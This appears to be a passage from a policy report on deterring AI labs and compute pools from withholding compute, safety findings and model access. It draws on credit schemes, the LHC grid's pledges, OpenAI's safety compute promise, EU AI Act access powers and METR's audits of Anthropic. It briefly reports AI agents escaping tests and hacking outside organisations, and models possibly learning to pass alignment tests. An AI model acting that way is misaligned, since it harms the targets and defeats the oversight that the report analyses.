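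The effort needed to rediscover a finding is a poor guide to the harm done by withholding it. An engineer might find a dangerous flaw in an afternoon, while another team spends a year on a result that changes nothing. The effort also looks smaller once everyone knows where to look. A better guide is the finding's marginal product, meaning how much damage the other labs could have prevented had they known earlier. Nobody can calculate this precisely, but a few broad categories might be enough, as they were for kidneys. Reviewers could classify a finding by how new, well supported and urgent it was on the day the lab could first have shared it, ideally without knowing which lab it came from.

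## How can a compute pool deter members from holding machines back?

Compute is easier to count than model access or safety findings, and a pool can give compute back to the members that lend it. A member that shares a machine today can earn a credit, a recorded claim on future use of the pool. A member that holds its machine back doesn't earn that credit, so it has less computing time later, and nobody has to prove a motive or collect a fine.

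### Credits for lending

Zahedi and Freeman illustrate the problem with three rounds of sharing among the three members from the first section, who own one machine each. A and B always want two machines. C wants none in the first two rounds and six in the third. A pool without credits divides the machines in each round as evenly as the requests allow and ignores earlier rounds. A and B get one and a half machines each in the first two rounds, and everyone gets one in the third. Over the three rounds, C gets a total of one machine and A and B get four each, although C lent its machine twice.

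C would lose nothing by switching its machine off until it needed it:

| | A | B | C | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credits, C lends | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| No credits, C holds back for two rounds | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Credits, C lends | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Credits, C holds back for two rounds | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Members always contribute in Zahedi and Freeman's model, so the rows in which C holds back extend their example. Without credits, even a small electricity bill or a slight wish to slow A and B down would make C hold back. With credits, C loses 2 by holding back.

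The credits in the table follow LendRecoup, a rule that Zahedi and Freeman designed. Everyone starts with no credits, and after each round

new credits = old credits + machines owned − machines received.

When there aren't enough machines, each member can claim as many as it owns, plus any credits it has or minus any it owes. The pool meets these claims before it gives anyone more. After two rounds, C has 2 credits, and A and B owe 1 each, so in the third round C can claim three machines and A and B can claim none. Any machines left go to the members that have received the least relative to what they own.

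LendRecoup meets a standard that Zahedi and Freeman call credit fairness. A rule is credit fair if it can keep a record of credits such that:

- lending never costs a member credits, and borrowing never earns any
- a lender earns at least one credit for each unit that the others use beyond what they own
- the total number of credits never grows
- a member without debts can always use its own machines, and a member in debt gives up no more than it owes
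- nobody receives more than its own machines plus credits while another member with unmet needs receives less than that

Karma, an earlier rule by Vuppalapati and colleagues, guarantees each member a fixed fraction of its own machines in every round and gives the rest to the members that have received least so far. If the fraction is zero, C again ends with 3 machines. But if C kept its machine off and used nothing, it would also have received very little, so it would still be first in line in the third round and would get 2.33 machines. It would lose only 0.67 of a machine by holding back. Credits for lending therefore deter holding back more strongly than priority for members that have received little.

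Zahedi and Freeman also simulated 50 members over 500 rounds of 15 minutes, with demand taken from a Google computing cluster in 2011. Under Karma, with the guaranteed fraction at one half, about 36% of members got less computing than they would have had alone, and the worst-off member lost about 4%. In a real pool, such members might leave. Nobody lost under LendRecoup. The whole pool did the same amount of useful work under every rule, because none of the rules left a machine idle while someone could use it.

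### A lie that credits reward

Zahedi and Freeman prove that no anonymous rule, meaning one that ignores who the members are, can be credit fair, efficient and strategyproof at once. A rule is efficient if no machine is wasted while someone could use it, and strategyproof if no member can gain by misstating its needs.

The proof uses a single example, in which three members again own one machine each:

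| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X needs | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Y needs | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Z needs | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| X receives if it is honest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| X receives if it claims to need nothing in round 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |

X's false claim lets Y borrow two machines in the first round instead of one. Y is then still in debt in the fifth round and cannot claim its own machine, so X gets all three. X gains half a machine overall, at Z's expense.

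This weakness matters less for withholding than it may seem, because X profits by lending a machine it needed rather than holding one back, and it has to foresee demand four rounds ahead. Under LendRecoup, no member can gain in the current round by misstating its needs. A pool that also ruled out gains in later rounds would have to give up efficiency or credit fairness, and without credit fairness C might have no reason to lend.

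Pools that set prices instead of keeping credits face a similar problem. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) shows that when prices follow recent demand closely, members can inflate or hold back their requests to shift later prices in their favour. The paper's remedy is to fix prices for several rounds at a time, charge each member for displacing the others, and add random rounds in which a false report leaves the member worse off. Reports then become nearly truthful, and the average loss per round shrinks towards zero as the pool keeps running. Members in this model request machines but do not supply any, so the paper does not establish whether the remedy would stop an owner from withdrawing supply to raise prices.

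### Where credits fall short

LendRecoup assumes that all machines are identical and that the pool knows how many each member owns. If a member owns 20 machines and declares ten, the pool has no record of the other ten. The member still has some reason to offer those when they are idle, because only lending earns credits. If machines differ, a member can lend old ones and spend the credits on new ones, so the pool first needs to value them using one of the methods for unlike goods described in the previous section.

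Credits are also worth little to some members. A campus that never runs short of machines has no use for them, and a lab that wants to delay a competitor may gladly give them up. In the earlier example, a lab gains 500 by withdrawing ten processors. Renting the same processors would cost 10, so the lost credits would be worth only about 10. Credits work best on members that hold back out of indifference or because they have never gained from lending, and they do little to stop sabotage.

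They can even create a new reason to hold machines back. In the third round, A and B receive nothing because they owe C. If A withdraws its machine just before that round, it can use the machine itself and end with 4 instead of 3. If B also withdraws, C gets back only its own machine, and its two loans go unpaid. A real pool could limit how much a member may owe, or use the deposits and notice periods described earlier.

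A pool can also reduce the burden of lending machines, so that fewer owners have an honest reason to refuse. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a report on how the UK should share its research computers, simulated two computer centres, one mostly idle and the other busy. When the centres worked separately, the average job waited 127.8 minutes. Sending every job wherever it would finish soonest cut the wait to 4.0 minutes, but it also moved nearly 6,000 jobs from the idle centre to the busy one. A stricter rule, which allowed a transfer only if it saved enough time and the receiving centre had room, sent fewer than 1,800 jobs to the busy centre and gave an average wait of 9.0 minutes. The report did not measure the harm to each centre's own users, so the benefit to owners is plausible but unproven. The stricter rule is probably worth the extra five minutes of waiting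 if it persuades an owner to stay in the pool.

### Charges for unused bookings

Hoarding can leave a pool as short of machines as withholding does. Schedulers, the programs that decide when each job runs, often stop a job that outlasts its booking. Users therefore book more time than they expect to need. Zachariadis and colleagues describe a charge on the excess:

user's gain = value of the job − cost of waiting − rate × (hours booked − hours used).

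If the job outlasts its booking, the user gets nothing.

Suppose a job is worth 100 and takes 8 hours nine times out of ten, but 14 hours otherwise. Booking 14 hours ensures the job finishes but leaves an average of 5.4 hours unused. Booking 8 hours carries a 10% chance of losing the job, an average loss of 10. Leaving waiting time aside, the user will book 14 hours as long as the charge per unused hour is below about 1.85. With a higher charge, the user will book 8 hours, and one job in ten will run for 8 hours and produce nothing, which is a poor result unless the time saved is very valuable to someone else. A gentler rule would return the unfinished job to the queue and charge for the extra hours.

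Zachariadis and colleagues propose these charges but did not simulate them. In a related experiment, they shortened the running times of a fifth of the jobs, which cut the average wait from 222 to 195 minutes. Waiting times also changed for jobs they had left alone, so one user's running time affects other users' waits. But the experiment shortened the jobs themselves, and a more honest booking for a job of the same length might help less.

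Some British centres already act when projects leave computing time unused. DiRAC, which serves theoretical physicists and astronomers, gives projects credits that expire every quarter. It reviews small projects that use less than 50% of their allocation and large ones that use less than 80%. Expiry prevents hoarding, but it gives projects with spare credits a reason to run low-value jobs before the quarter ends. Expiry would also weaken the reward for lending. C would have reached the third round with one credit instead of two if its credits had lasted only one round.

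The records may be misleading because most centres count all the machines that users have reserved, including idle ones. A group that books 60 processors and runs jobs on ten would appear to use all 60. Zachariadis and colleagues recommend dividing actual use by reserved capacity, which gives one-sixth here, and reporting a measure of results alongside it. They also recommend that penalties for repeated overbooking rise gradually, with a right of appeal and a grace period for newcomers, who often cannot estimate how long a job will take.

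### Paying for idle machines

A pool can instead pay members to hand idle machines back. *Optimal Repurchasing Contract Design for Efficient Utilization of Computing Resources* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) analyses a company that rents out computers and wants to recover idle ones for new customers. The company does not know how many idle machines each client has or how much the client values keeping them, so it offers a menu of contracts, each with a number of machines and a payment, and lets clients choose.

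Suppose two clients each have ten idle machines. One values them at 2 each and the other at 5, but the company cannot tell which is which. It can rent the machines to new customers for 7 each:

| Offer | Machines returned | Rent from new customers | Payments to clients | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 for ten machines | 20 | 140 | 100 | 40 |
| 20 for ten machines | 10 | 70 | 20 | 50 |

The company has to offer 50 to get machines from the second client, and the first client will then take 50 as well. The company earns more by offering 20 and leaving ten machines idle, even though a new customer would pay 7 for a machine that its holder values at only 5. A pool run for its members could offer 50, because it does not need to maximise profit. In Deng and colleagues' model, the company also recovers more machines if it faces a penalty for failing to supply new customers.

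Deng and colleagues present a theory without experiments and take the number of machines each client holds as given. In a free pool, members could respond to payments for idle machines by booking machines just to sell them back. The clients in the example would not profit from this if they had paid 7 to rent each machine. Such payments therefore suit a pool that charges for bookings much better than one that gives them away.

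### How the physicists' grid checks its members

Credits and charges depend on an accurate record of what each member supplied. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG), which processes data from the Large Hadron Collider at the physics laboratory CERN, has kept such records for many years. A WLCG strategy document (2023) describes the grid as having more than a million processor cores at 165 sites in 42 countries.

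The LCG Collaboration's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2004), an early draft of the grid's agreement, sets out the basic method. Each large centre pledges a level of service for the current year and gives its plans for the next four. Once a year, a board of funding agencies and CERN managers receives figures on what each centre pledged, what it made available and what the physicists used. The grid credits each centre for what it made available, even when demand is low.

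These records can show when a centre has broken its pledge, but they don't reveal every case of withholding. Under the draft, a centre may own machines it has not pledged, and the grid neither counts nor monitors them. A centre could therefore pledge half of what it could spare and still have a perfect record. Newer rules partly prevent this. WLCG's *Sample MoU* now comes with minimum levels of computing and service for members, and rules for a group that scrutinises computing needs.

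The grid compares different types of processor using HEPScore23, a benchmark it adopted in April 2023 (Giordano, 2026, *HEPiX Benchmarking Working Group Report*). The benchmark runs real physics software on each type of machine, and Zachariadis and colleagues report that its results are reproducible to within 1% on the two main processor designs. Dewhurst (2026) reports that the UK's main centre for the grid bought 26 servers, rated at 11,034 HEPScore23 units each, for £3.61 a unit. A pool could use such a market price to set the cost of replacing a missing contribution.

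This method does not yet cover graphics processors, the chips that matter most for AI. Smirnova (2026) reports that none of the collider's experiments is ready to request or accept pledges of these processors, and physicists are still building a benchmark for them.

Even with a good unit, a pool needs an accurate count of hours. ALICE-USA (2026) lists two measurements of the computing that the same American sites delivered in March 2025. One system recorded about 13.6 million hours and the other 36.5 million. The two differed by less than 5% for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, so nearly all of the discrepancy came from the other sites. If a pool penalized missed pledges, the choice of system could determine whether a site was penalized.

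### Shortfalls without fines

The grid's draft agreement is not legally binding and sets no fines for missed pledges. Centres promise their best efforts within the limits of their funding. If the experiments need more machines than are available, the board can ask for more contributions or tell the experiments to reduce their requests.

Publishing the figures for each experiment is still useful, because totals can hide a serious shortage. In 2008, pledges of processing power from the large centres fell only 5% short of requirements overall, according to Foffano (2008). But ALICE, one of the main experiments, was 45% short, while another experiment had 43% more than it needed.

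Members may supply more compute than they pledge. For 2022, the large centres pledged ALICE 10% less processing power than the grid's scrutiny group had recommended, but figures from Sinervo (2023) show that ALICE used 13% more than the centres had pledged. Centres may promise cautiously and then deliver what they can. This does little harm if the extra machines arrive every year, but it makes planning harder, and a fine for missed pledges would encourage even more cautious promises.

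The University of Bern's site reports that it cut its storage pledge for April 2026 to 500 terabytes, although it had 2.2 petabytes, to draw attention to problems with national funding (UniBE, 2026). It also cut its processing pledge to 1,000 units, less than a tenth of the capacity of one of the UK centre's new servers. It said it would not necessarily retire the storage it no longer pledged. An auditor who looked only at the pledge would therefore see a large withdrawal, while a record of what was available might show no change.

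The grid probably manages without fines because the agencies that pay for the machines also pay many of the physicists who need the results. A centre that fell short would hurt its own country's researchers. Competing AI labs have much less of this shared interest, so they could keep records like the grid's but should not expect the same goodwill from members.

### OpenAI's 20%

A similar problem arises inside a single company when teams compete for the same machines. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would study how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this research over the next four years.

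OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its computing budget had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. That summer, OpenAI told US senators in a letter that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

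Both accounts could be true, because Fortune's sources were describing one team and the letter was about the whole company. But OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how to calculate the 20%, and the possible readings differ greatly. Suppose the company had 100 units of compute a year in July 2023 and its capacity doubled every year. A fifth of the original capacity would come to 80 units over four years, while a fifth of everything the company used in that time would be 300 units. The smaller figure fits the wording better, and would be about 5% of the total used. If "secured" included machines that OpenAI had ordered but not received, the promise would be larger than 80 units.

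The timing is just as unclear. If OpenAI had spread the 80 units evenly, the work would have received about 17 by May 2024. But OpenAI could have provided almost nothing by then and still kept its promise by July 2027. Refusing the team's requests in the first year was a bad sign, but it did not prove that OpenAI had broken its promise.

Safety work also overlaps with ordinary product development. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell. A company could count all of this work towards its 20%, while a researcher who expected the compute to go to long-term problems would count very little of it.

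The physicists' grid settles most of these points in advance:

| | LHC grid | OpenAI's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Benchmark units for each centre | A share of an undisclosed total |
| Deadline | Every year | After four years, with no interim targets |
| Purpose | Processing data for named experiments | Alignment research, or safety work in general |
| Evidence | Yearly figures for what was pledged, available and used | No reporting in the announcement |
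| If it falls short | A board seeks more machines or cuts requests | No stated consequence |

If a lab doesn't disclose its total compute, outsiders cannot easily estimate it. If a lab used 20 units out of 100 on safety and outsiders thought its total was 200, they would conclude that it had used 10% rather than 20%. Even a good estimate of the compute used for training would not be enough, because labs also use their machines for other work. To check a promised share, an auditor would need the lab's internal records of both its safety work and its total compute.

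### What a required safety share might achieve

Even if auditors could verify a safety share perfectly, labs might respond by changing how they use the rest of their compute. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that divide their compute among research on more capable models, safety research and customers. The labs compete for a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one of them would ruin all three. In the starting scenario, each lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%.

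Gan then imposes higher safety shares on every lab:

| Required safety share | Capability research that labs choose | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if a common rule also sets capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

A safety share of 25% lowers the risk from 75.0% to 53.6%. The risk stays above one half partly because extra safety compute has diminishing returns. In the model, half of the usual safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Five times the safety compute therefore produces only about 1.6 times as much learning.

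The labs also race faster. At a safety share of 25%, they put all of their remaining compute into capability research and none into serving customers. This probably overstates how real labs would respond, because the model leaves out revenue from customers.

The much lower risks in the last column require an extreme rule. With a safety share of 5%, the rule would cut capability research to 0.06% of compute and stretch 18 months of development to 69. Gan also assumed a starting risk of 75%, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The model is better evidence that labs might offset part of a safety requirement than of the size of the remaining risk.

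Gan assumes that every lab obeys the requirement. A real lab could relabel capability research as safety work, or understate its total to make its safety share look larger. A common limit on capability research would need even stricter checks, because a lab that secretly exceeded it would improve its chance of winning the prize.

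## What happens to a developer that withholds access to a model?

Anyone who wants to check a lab's safety work needs the lab to open its doors, and usually the lab can refuse. What a refusal costs depends mainly on who is asking:

| Who is refused | Duty to give access | Most a refusal can cost |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, for general-purpose models on the EU market | 3% of yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
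| Evaluator the developer has hired | Only what the contract or a voluntary promise provides | Bad publicity |
| Independent researcher | None for AI models, but large online platforms in the EU must share data | Nothing for an AI developer, 6% of turnover for a platform |
| Competitor or customer | Only if the developer is dominant and meets further conditions | 10% of turnover in the EU, and an order to supply |

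### Requests from the European Commission

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, two ways to examine a general-purpose model (one that can perform many tasks). It can first demand documents and information from the company. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, each request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself if the answers do not settle whether the company is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a large-scale risk. It can request access through the ordinary programming interface or by deeper means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

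Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse to give it access to a model for an evaluation. The Commission's *Article 101* makes this refusal an offence in itself, along with failing to answer a request for information and ignoring a measure the Commission has asked for. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company must have acted intentionally or negligently, and the Commission must hear its side before deciding. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

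This approach avoids much of what makes withholding hard to prove in electricity markets. The Commission does not have to estimate what an honest developer would have offered, because it can compare what it requested with what the developer provided. It also does not have to prove a strategic motive or actual harm. If a developer openly refuses, the Commission will know, because it made the request.

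An incomplete answer is much easier to hide than a refusal. A developer might give the Commission access to its model but leave out an internal test that went badly, and the Commission might never learn that the test existed. If the Commission detects one such omission in ten, even the maximum fine of 3% of turnover costs the developer only 0.3% on average. A developer with something to conceal therefore has good reason to cooperate publicly while omitting it.

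### Models that have not reached the market

The Commission's first big inquiry under these powers concerns incidents during tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked three organisations. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

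In October the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent Anthropic and OpenAI requests for information. It asked about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Both have replied. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. The inquiries concern the hacks, not a refusal of access, so they have not yet tested the fines for refusing.

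Developers may soon test whether the EU AI Act covers models they have not released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu quotes beside Article 91, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover a model that is still being tested. Because the exclusion is part of the definition, it would limit the Commission's power to request access as well as its power to fine.

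A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Act does not apply during testing, but does once a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This reading is sensible as policy but hard to reconcile with the Act's text. A company puts a product on the market by supplying it commercially, and a model that breaks out of a test has not been supplied to anyone. Bloomberg's sources suggest treating the incidents instead as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission might still have to show that the Act covers the model or duty involved.

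The answer matters because developers do not release every model they build. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If the lawyers are right, a developer could not be fined for refusing to let the Commission examine such a model. It could also avoid an evaluation by postponing a release, although it would lose sales in the meantime.

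### Auditors without legal powers

In the United States, a developer that refuses access to an outside auditor may be breaking a promise but not a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The companies agreed to monitor their models and to have the monitoring overseen by an internal team, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

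Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines the companies have since agreed to. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The board committees will "aim" to meet by then.

A company could meet every deadline without giving its auditor access to the model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no testing method, so an auditor might see only the monitoring software and a set of summaries. The company also chooses its auditor, whereas the Commission can appoint its own experts. An auditor hoping for another contract may be slow to complain publicly about what it could not see.

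How much an auditor sees depends on what it can negotiate. The most generous arrangement made public so far is Anthropic's with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may question these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

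Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's chapter on biological and chemical weapons, is in that tier. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

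A developer's right to veto evaluators' reports can mislead readers even if the developer never uses it. If the developer does use it, for example to block the three least favourable of ten reports on a model, the public sees seven honest reports that together give a false picture. Letting the developer black out part of a report is less harmful, provided the evaluator can disclose the redaction, because readers then know that something is missing.

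### What partial access does to a judgement

A limited review can find no problem simply because it missed one. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous flaw. An evaluator with shallow access would find the flaw in 30% of flawed models, and one with deep access would find it in 90%. Neither raises false alarms.

| | Shallow access | Deep access |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models found, out of 100 models | 3 | 9 |
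| Dangerous models missed | 7 | 1 |
| Chance that a model is dangerous after a clean review | 7.2% | 1.1% |

A shallow review that finds no problem lowers the estimated chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 7.2%. A developer that allows only a shallow review can still truthfully advertise that an independent evaluator found no problem.

In October 2026, METR reviewed how Anthropic had assessed the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). The reviewers had only the internal version of Anthropic's report and could not run tests or examine the underlying data (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

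The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. They had much less confidence in the company's evidence about its safeguards and the models' aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. As far as anyone knows, limited access did not lead them to a wrong conclusion, but it left them unable to say how they would have detected an error.

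In the same review, Jurkovic and colleagues also considered examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its risk report. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. One case is not enough to show that omissions usually make a company look better, but it means readers can't assume they are harmless.

Deeper access revealed a disagreement on another question. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and extensive internal data for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In May, with some non-public material but less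 access, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier version of the section and found that its argument did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. The two reviews covered different models, so the change can't be attributed to access alone. But METR moved from criticising Anthropic's argument to making its own estimate, as one would hope with better access.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were also commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster.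 He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Keeping a research method secret protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors and may also slow a dangerous race, so an outsider looking at a redacted page can't easily tell which reason was behind it. But METR has seen the evidence, so it could judge whether a redaction was wider than the danger required. It also has the right to report which of its findings depended on redacted material.

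Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that a trusted evaluator is enough. She argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to verify safety claims in a standard way. It is hard to tell, for instance, whether training has merely taught a model to do well on tests of its alignment. Other researchers therefore need to see the evidence and debate what it means. This case for openness is stronger than the usual one about trust because it applies even if the evaluator is honest and competent. METR itself says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

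### Researchers and the fine against X

Independent researchers have no general right to examine an AI model. If a developer closes their accounts or rejects their applications, they can complain, but they usually have no enforceable right to access. The closest thing to a penalty for obstructing them is in another EU law, the Digital Services Act. It requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give qualified researchers access to publicly available data to study risks to society.

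On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. X's paid blue checkmark deceived users, and its archive of advertisements was too hard to use (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). X also obstructed researchers, who could no longer gather data independently and met many obstacles in X's own procedure for requesting it (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). That procedure resembles economic withholding in an electricity market.

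The Commission announced a single €120 million fine for all three breaches, so the total does not show how much was for obstructing research. An equal split would be €40 million per breach, but the breaches may not have been equally serious. The deadlines that came with the fine may matter more to researchers, because a fine alone does not give them access to data. X had 90 working days, until the spring of 2026, to fix its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers. The Commission then had a month to make a final decision. X risked further penalties if it did not comply, according to EDRi's *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025).

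A similar duty for AI developers would work best for ordinary access. The data in the X case were already public, so sharing them with researchers carried little risk, and X would have struggled to argue otherwise. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that sells a model to the public but bans researchers who publish criticism of it. It would not settle whether researchers should see the model's internal workings, which are not public and might be a target for theft.

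### Competitors and customers

A company is normally free to choose whom it sells to, even if it refuses because the buyer is a competitor. EU competition law makes an exception for dominant companies. The Court of Justice set out the classic conditions in 1998, after the Austrian newspaper publisher Oscar Bronner asked to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. Refusing access is an abuse if

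- the buyer cannot do business without it
- the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the buyer
- the dominant company has no objective justification.

Bronner failed on the first condition because it could sell its newspaper through shops and by post, or help to build another network.

In 2025 the Court relaxed that condition for platforms that a dominant company has built for others to use. Google had refused to make an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The Court held that such a refusal could be an abuse if the platform made the app more attractive, even if the app could operate without it. Google could still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or integrity. A model that a developer sells through a programming interface is also built for others to use, so the looser test might apply to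 it, although the Court has not decided this.

American courts interfere less. The Supreme Court's best-known ruling against a refusal to deal concerned a ski company in Aspen that ended a profitable joint ticket with a smaller rival in the 1970s. The Court took the company's willingness to give up that profit as a sign that it wanted to damage the rival. In 2004 the Court described the case as at or near the limit of what the law forbids.

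Windsurf was also an existing customer, and Anthropic cut it off for a reason that involved a competitor. But a claim against Anthropic would probably have failed at the start, because Windsurf could buy coding models from several other companies. The first question in competition law is whether customers have other suppliers, which is much the same question as in the pivotal test for electricity.

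The harder case is a model that is clearly ahead of all others but also dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. A security company outside Project Glasswing, whose partners had earlier access, could have complained that it was unable to compete with them.

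It would first have to show that Anthropic was dominant, which is difficult when a lead lasts only a few months. If it succeeded, Anthropic could point to the risk of misuse. That defence would be strong if Anthropic had chosen partners by how securely they could handle the model, but weak if it had admitted friendly companies with poor security and excluded rivals with good security. The defence would also weaken once everyone but one competitor had access, as in the invented case of the lab that closed access to its model.

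Amodei argues that the delay shows good faith because Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of its lead. In the Aspen case, giving up profit counted against the company. Both inferences can be right, because a company may accept a loss either to prevent harm or to weaken a competitor and earn the money back later. Which one applies depends on whether the company could expect to recover its loss. Keeping a model from nearly everyone gives competitors time to catch up, so it is a poor way to exclude a particular one. Refusing access to a single rival sacrifices far less and deserves more suspicion.

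Developers may also defend a refusal by citing a lack of capacity. In October 2025 Meta announced that companies whose main product is a general-purpose AI assistant could no longer use WhatsApp's business tools, although Meta's own assistant stayed in the app. The Commission opened an investigation in December. A WhatsApp spokesperson said that chatbots put a strain on systems not designed for them, according to Business Day's *EU launches competition probe into Meta over use of AI in WhatsApp* (2025). But businesses could still use AI for secondary purposes such as customer support, according to Mondaq's *AI Tools Under The Antitrust Spotlight*. If the problem was the number of messages, a limit on messages would have addressed it more directly than a rule based on what the sender sells. The case concerns access to customers rather than to a model, but a developer that withholds a model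 because it is short of processors could also be asked why it didn't limit usage instead.

Competition cases are also slow. They usually take years, and a developer's lead may last only months. Mondaq reports that the Commission was considering interim measures against Meta, which would apply while the investigation continued, but that it had used this power in only one earlier case. Without such measures, a model could be obsolete by the time a customer wins the right to buy it.

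### Does turnover measure harm?

The maximum fine in the AI Act depends on a company's sales, not on the harm it does, so the two can differ widely. In the example of shallow and deep access, deep access finds six dangerous models in every 100 that shallow access misses. If each of those would have done €10 billion of harm, refusing deep access to one model causes an expected loss of 6% of €10 billion, or €600 million.

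| Developer's yearly turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of the expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | 2.5% |
| €1 billion | €30 million | 5% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | 100% |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | 250% |

The Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the offence, so it could fine the largest developer €600 million instead of the maximum €1.5 billion. But it could not fine a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells almost nothing more than €15 million, however dangerous its model. Turnover is an imperfect guide to harm. Harm may grow with sales when a popular chatbot gives bad advice, but an agent that breaks out of a test can do damage before the developer has sold anything.

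The size of the fine also depends on whose turnover counts. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reported that the Commission did not base its fine on the revenues of Elon Musk's wider business empire, and described the fine as lower than expected. For an AI lab inside a large group, the maximum fine could be many times higher if the Commission counted the whole group's turnover rather than the lab's, even though the harm from a refusal would be the same.

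EU competition fines track harm somewhat more closely. The European Commission takes up to 30% of the company's sales in the market that the abuse affected and multiplies that by the number of years the abuse lasted. It then caps the fine at 10% of the company's total turnover. Basing the fine on sales would not suit a refused safety evaluation, because the people at risk may not be customers.

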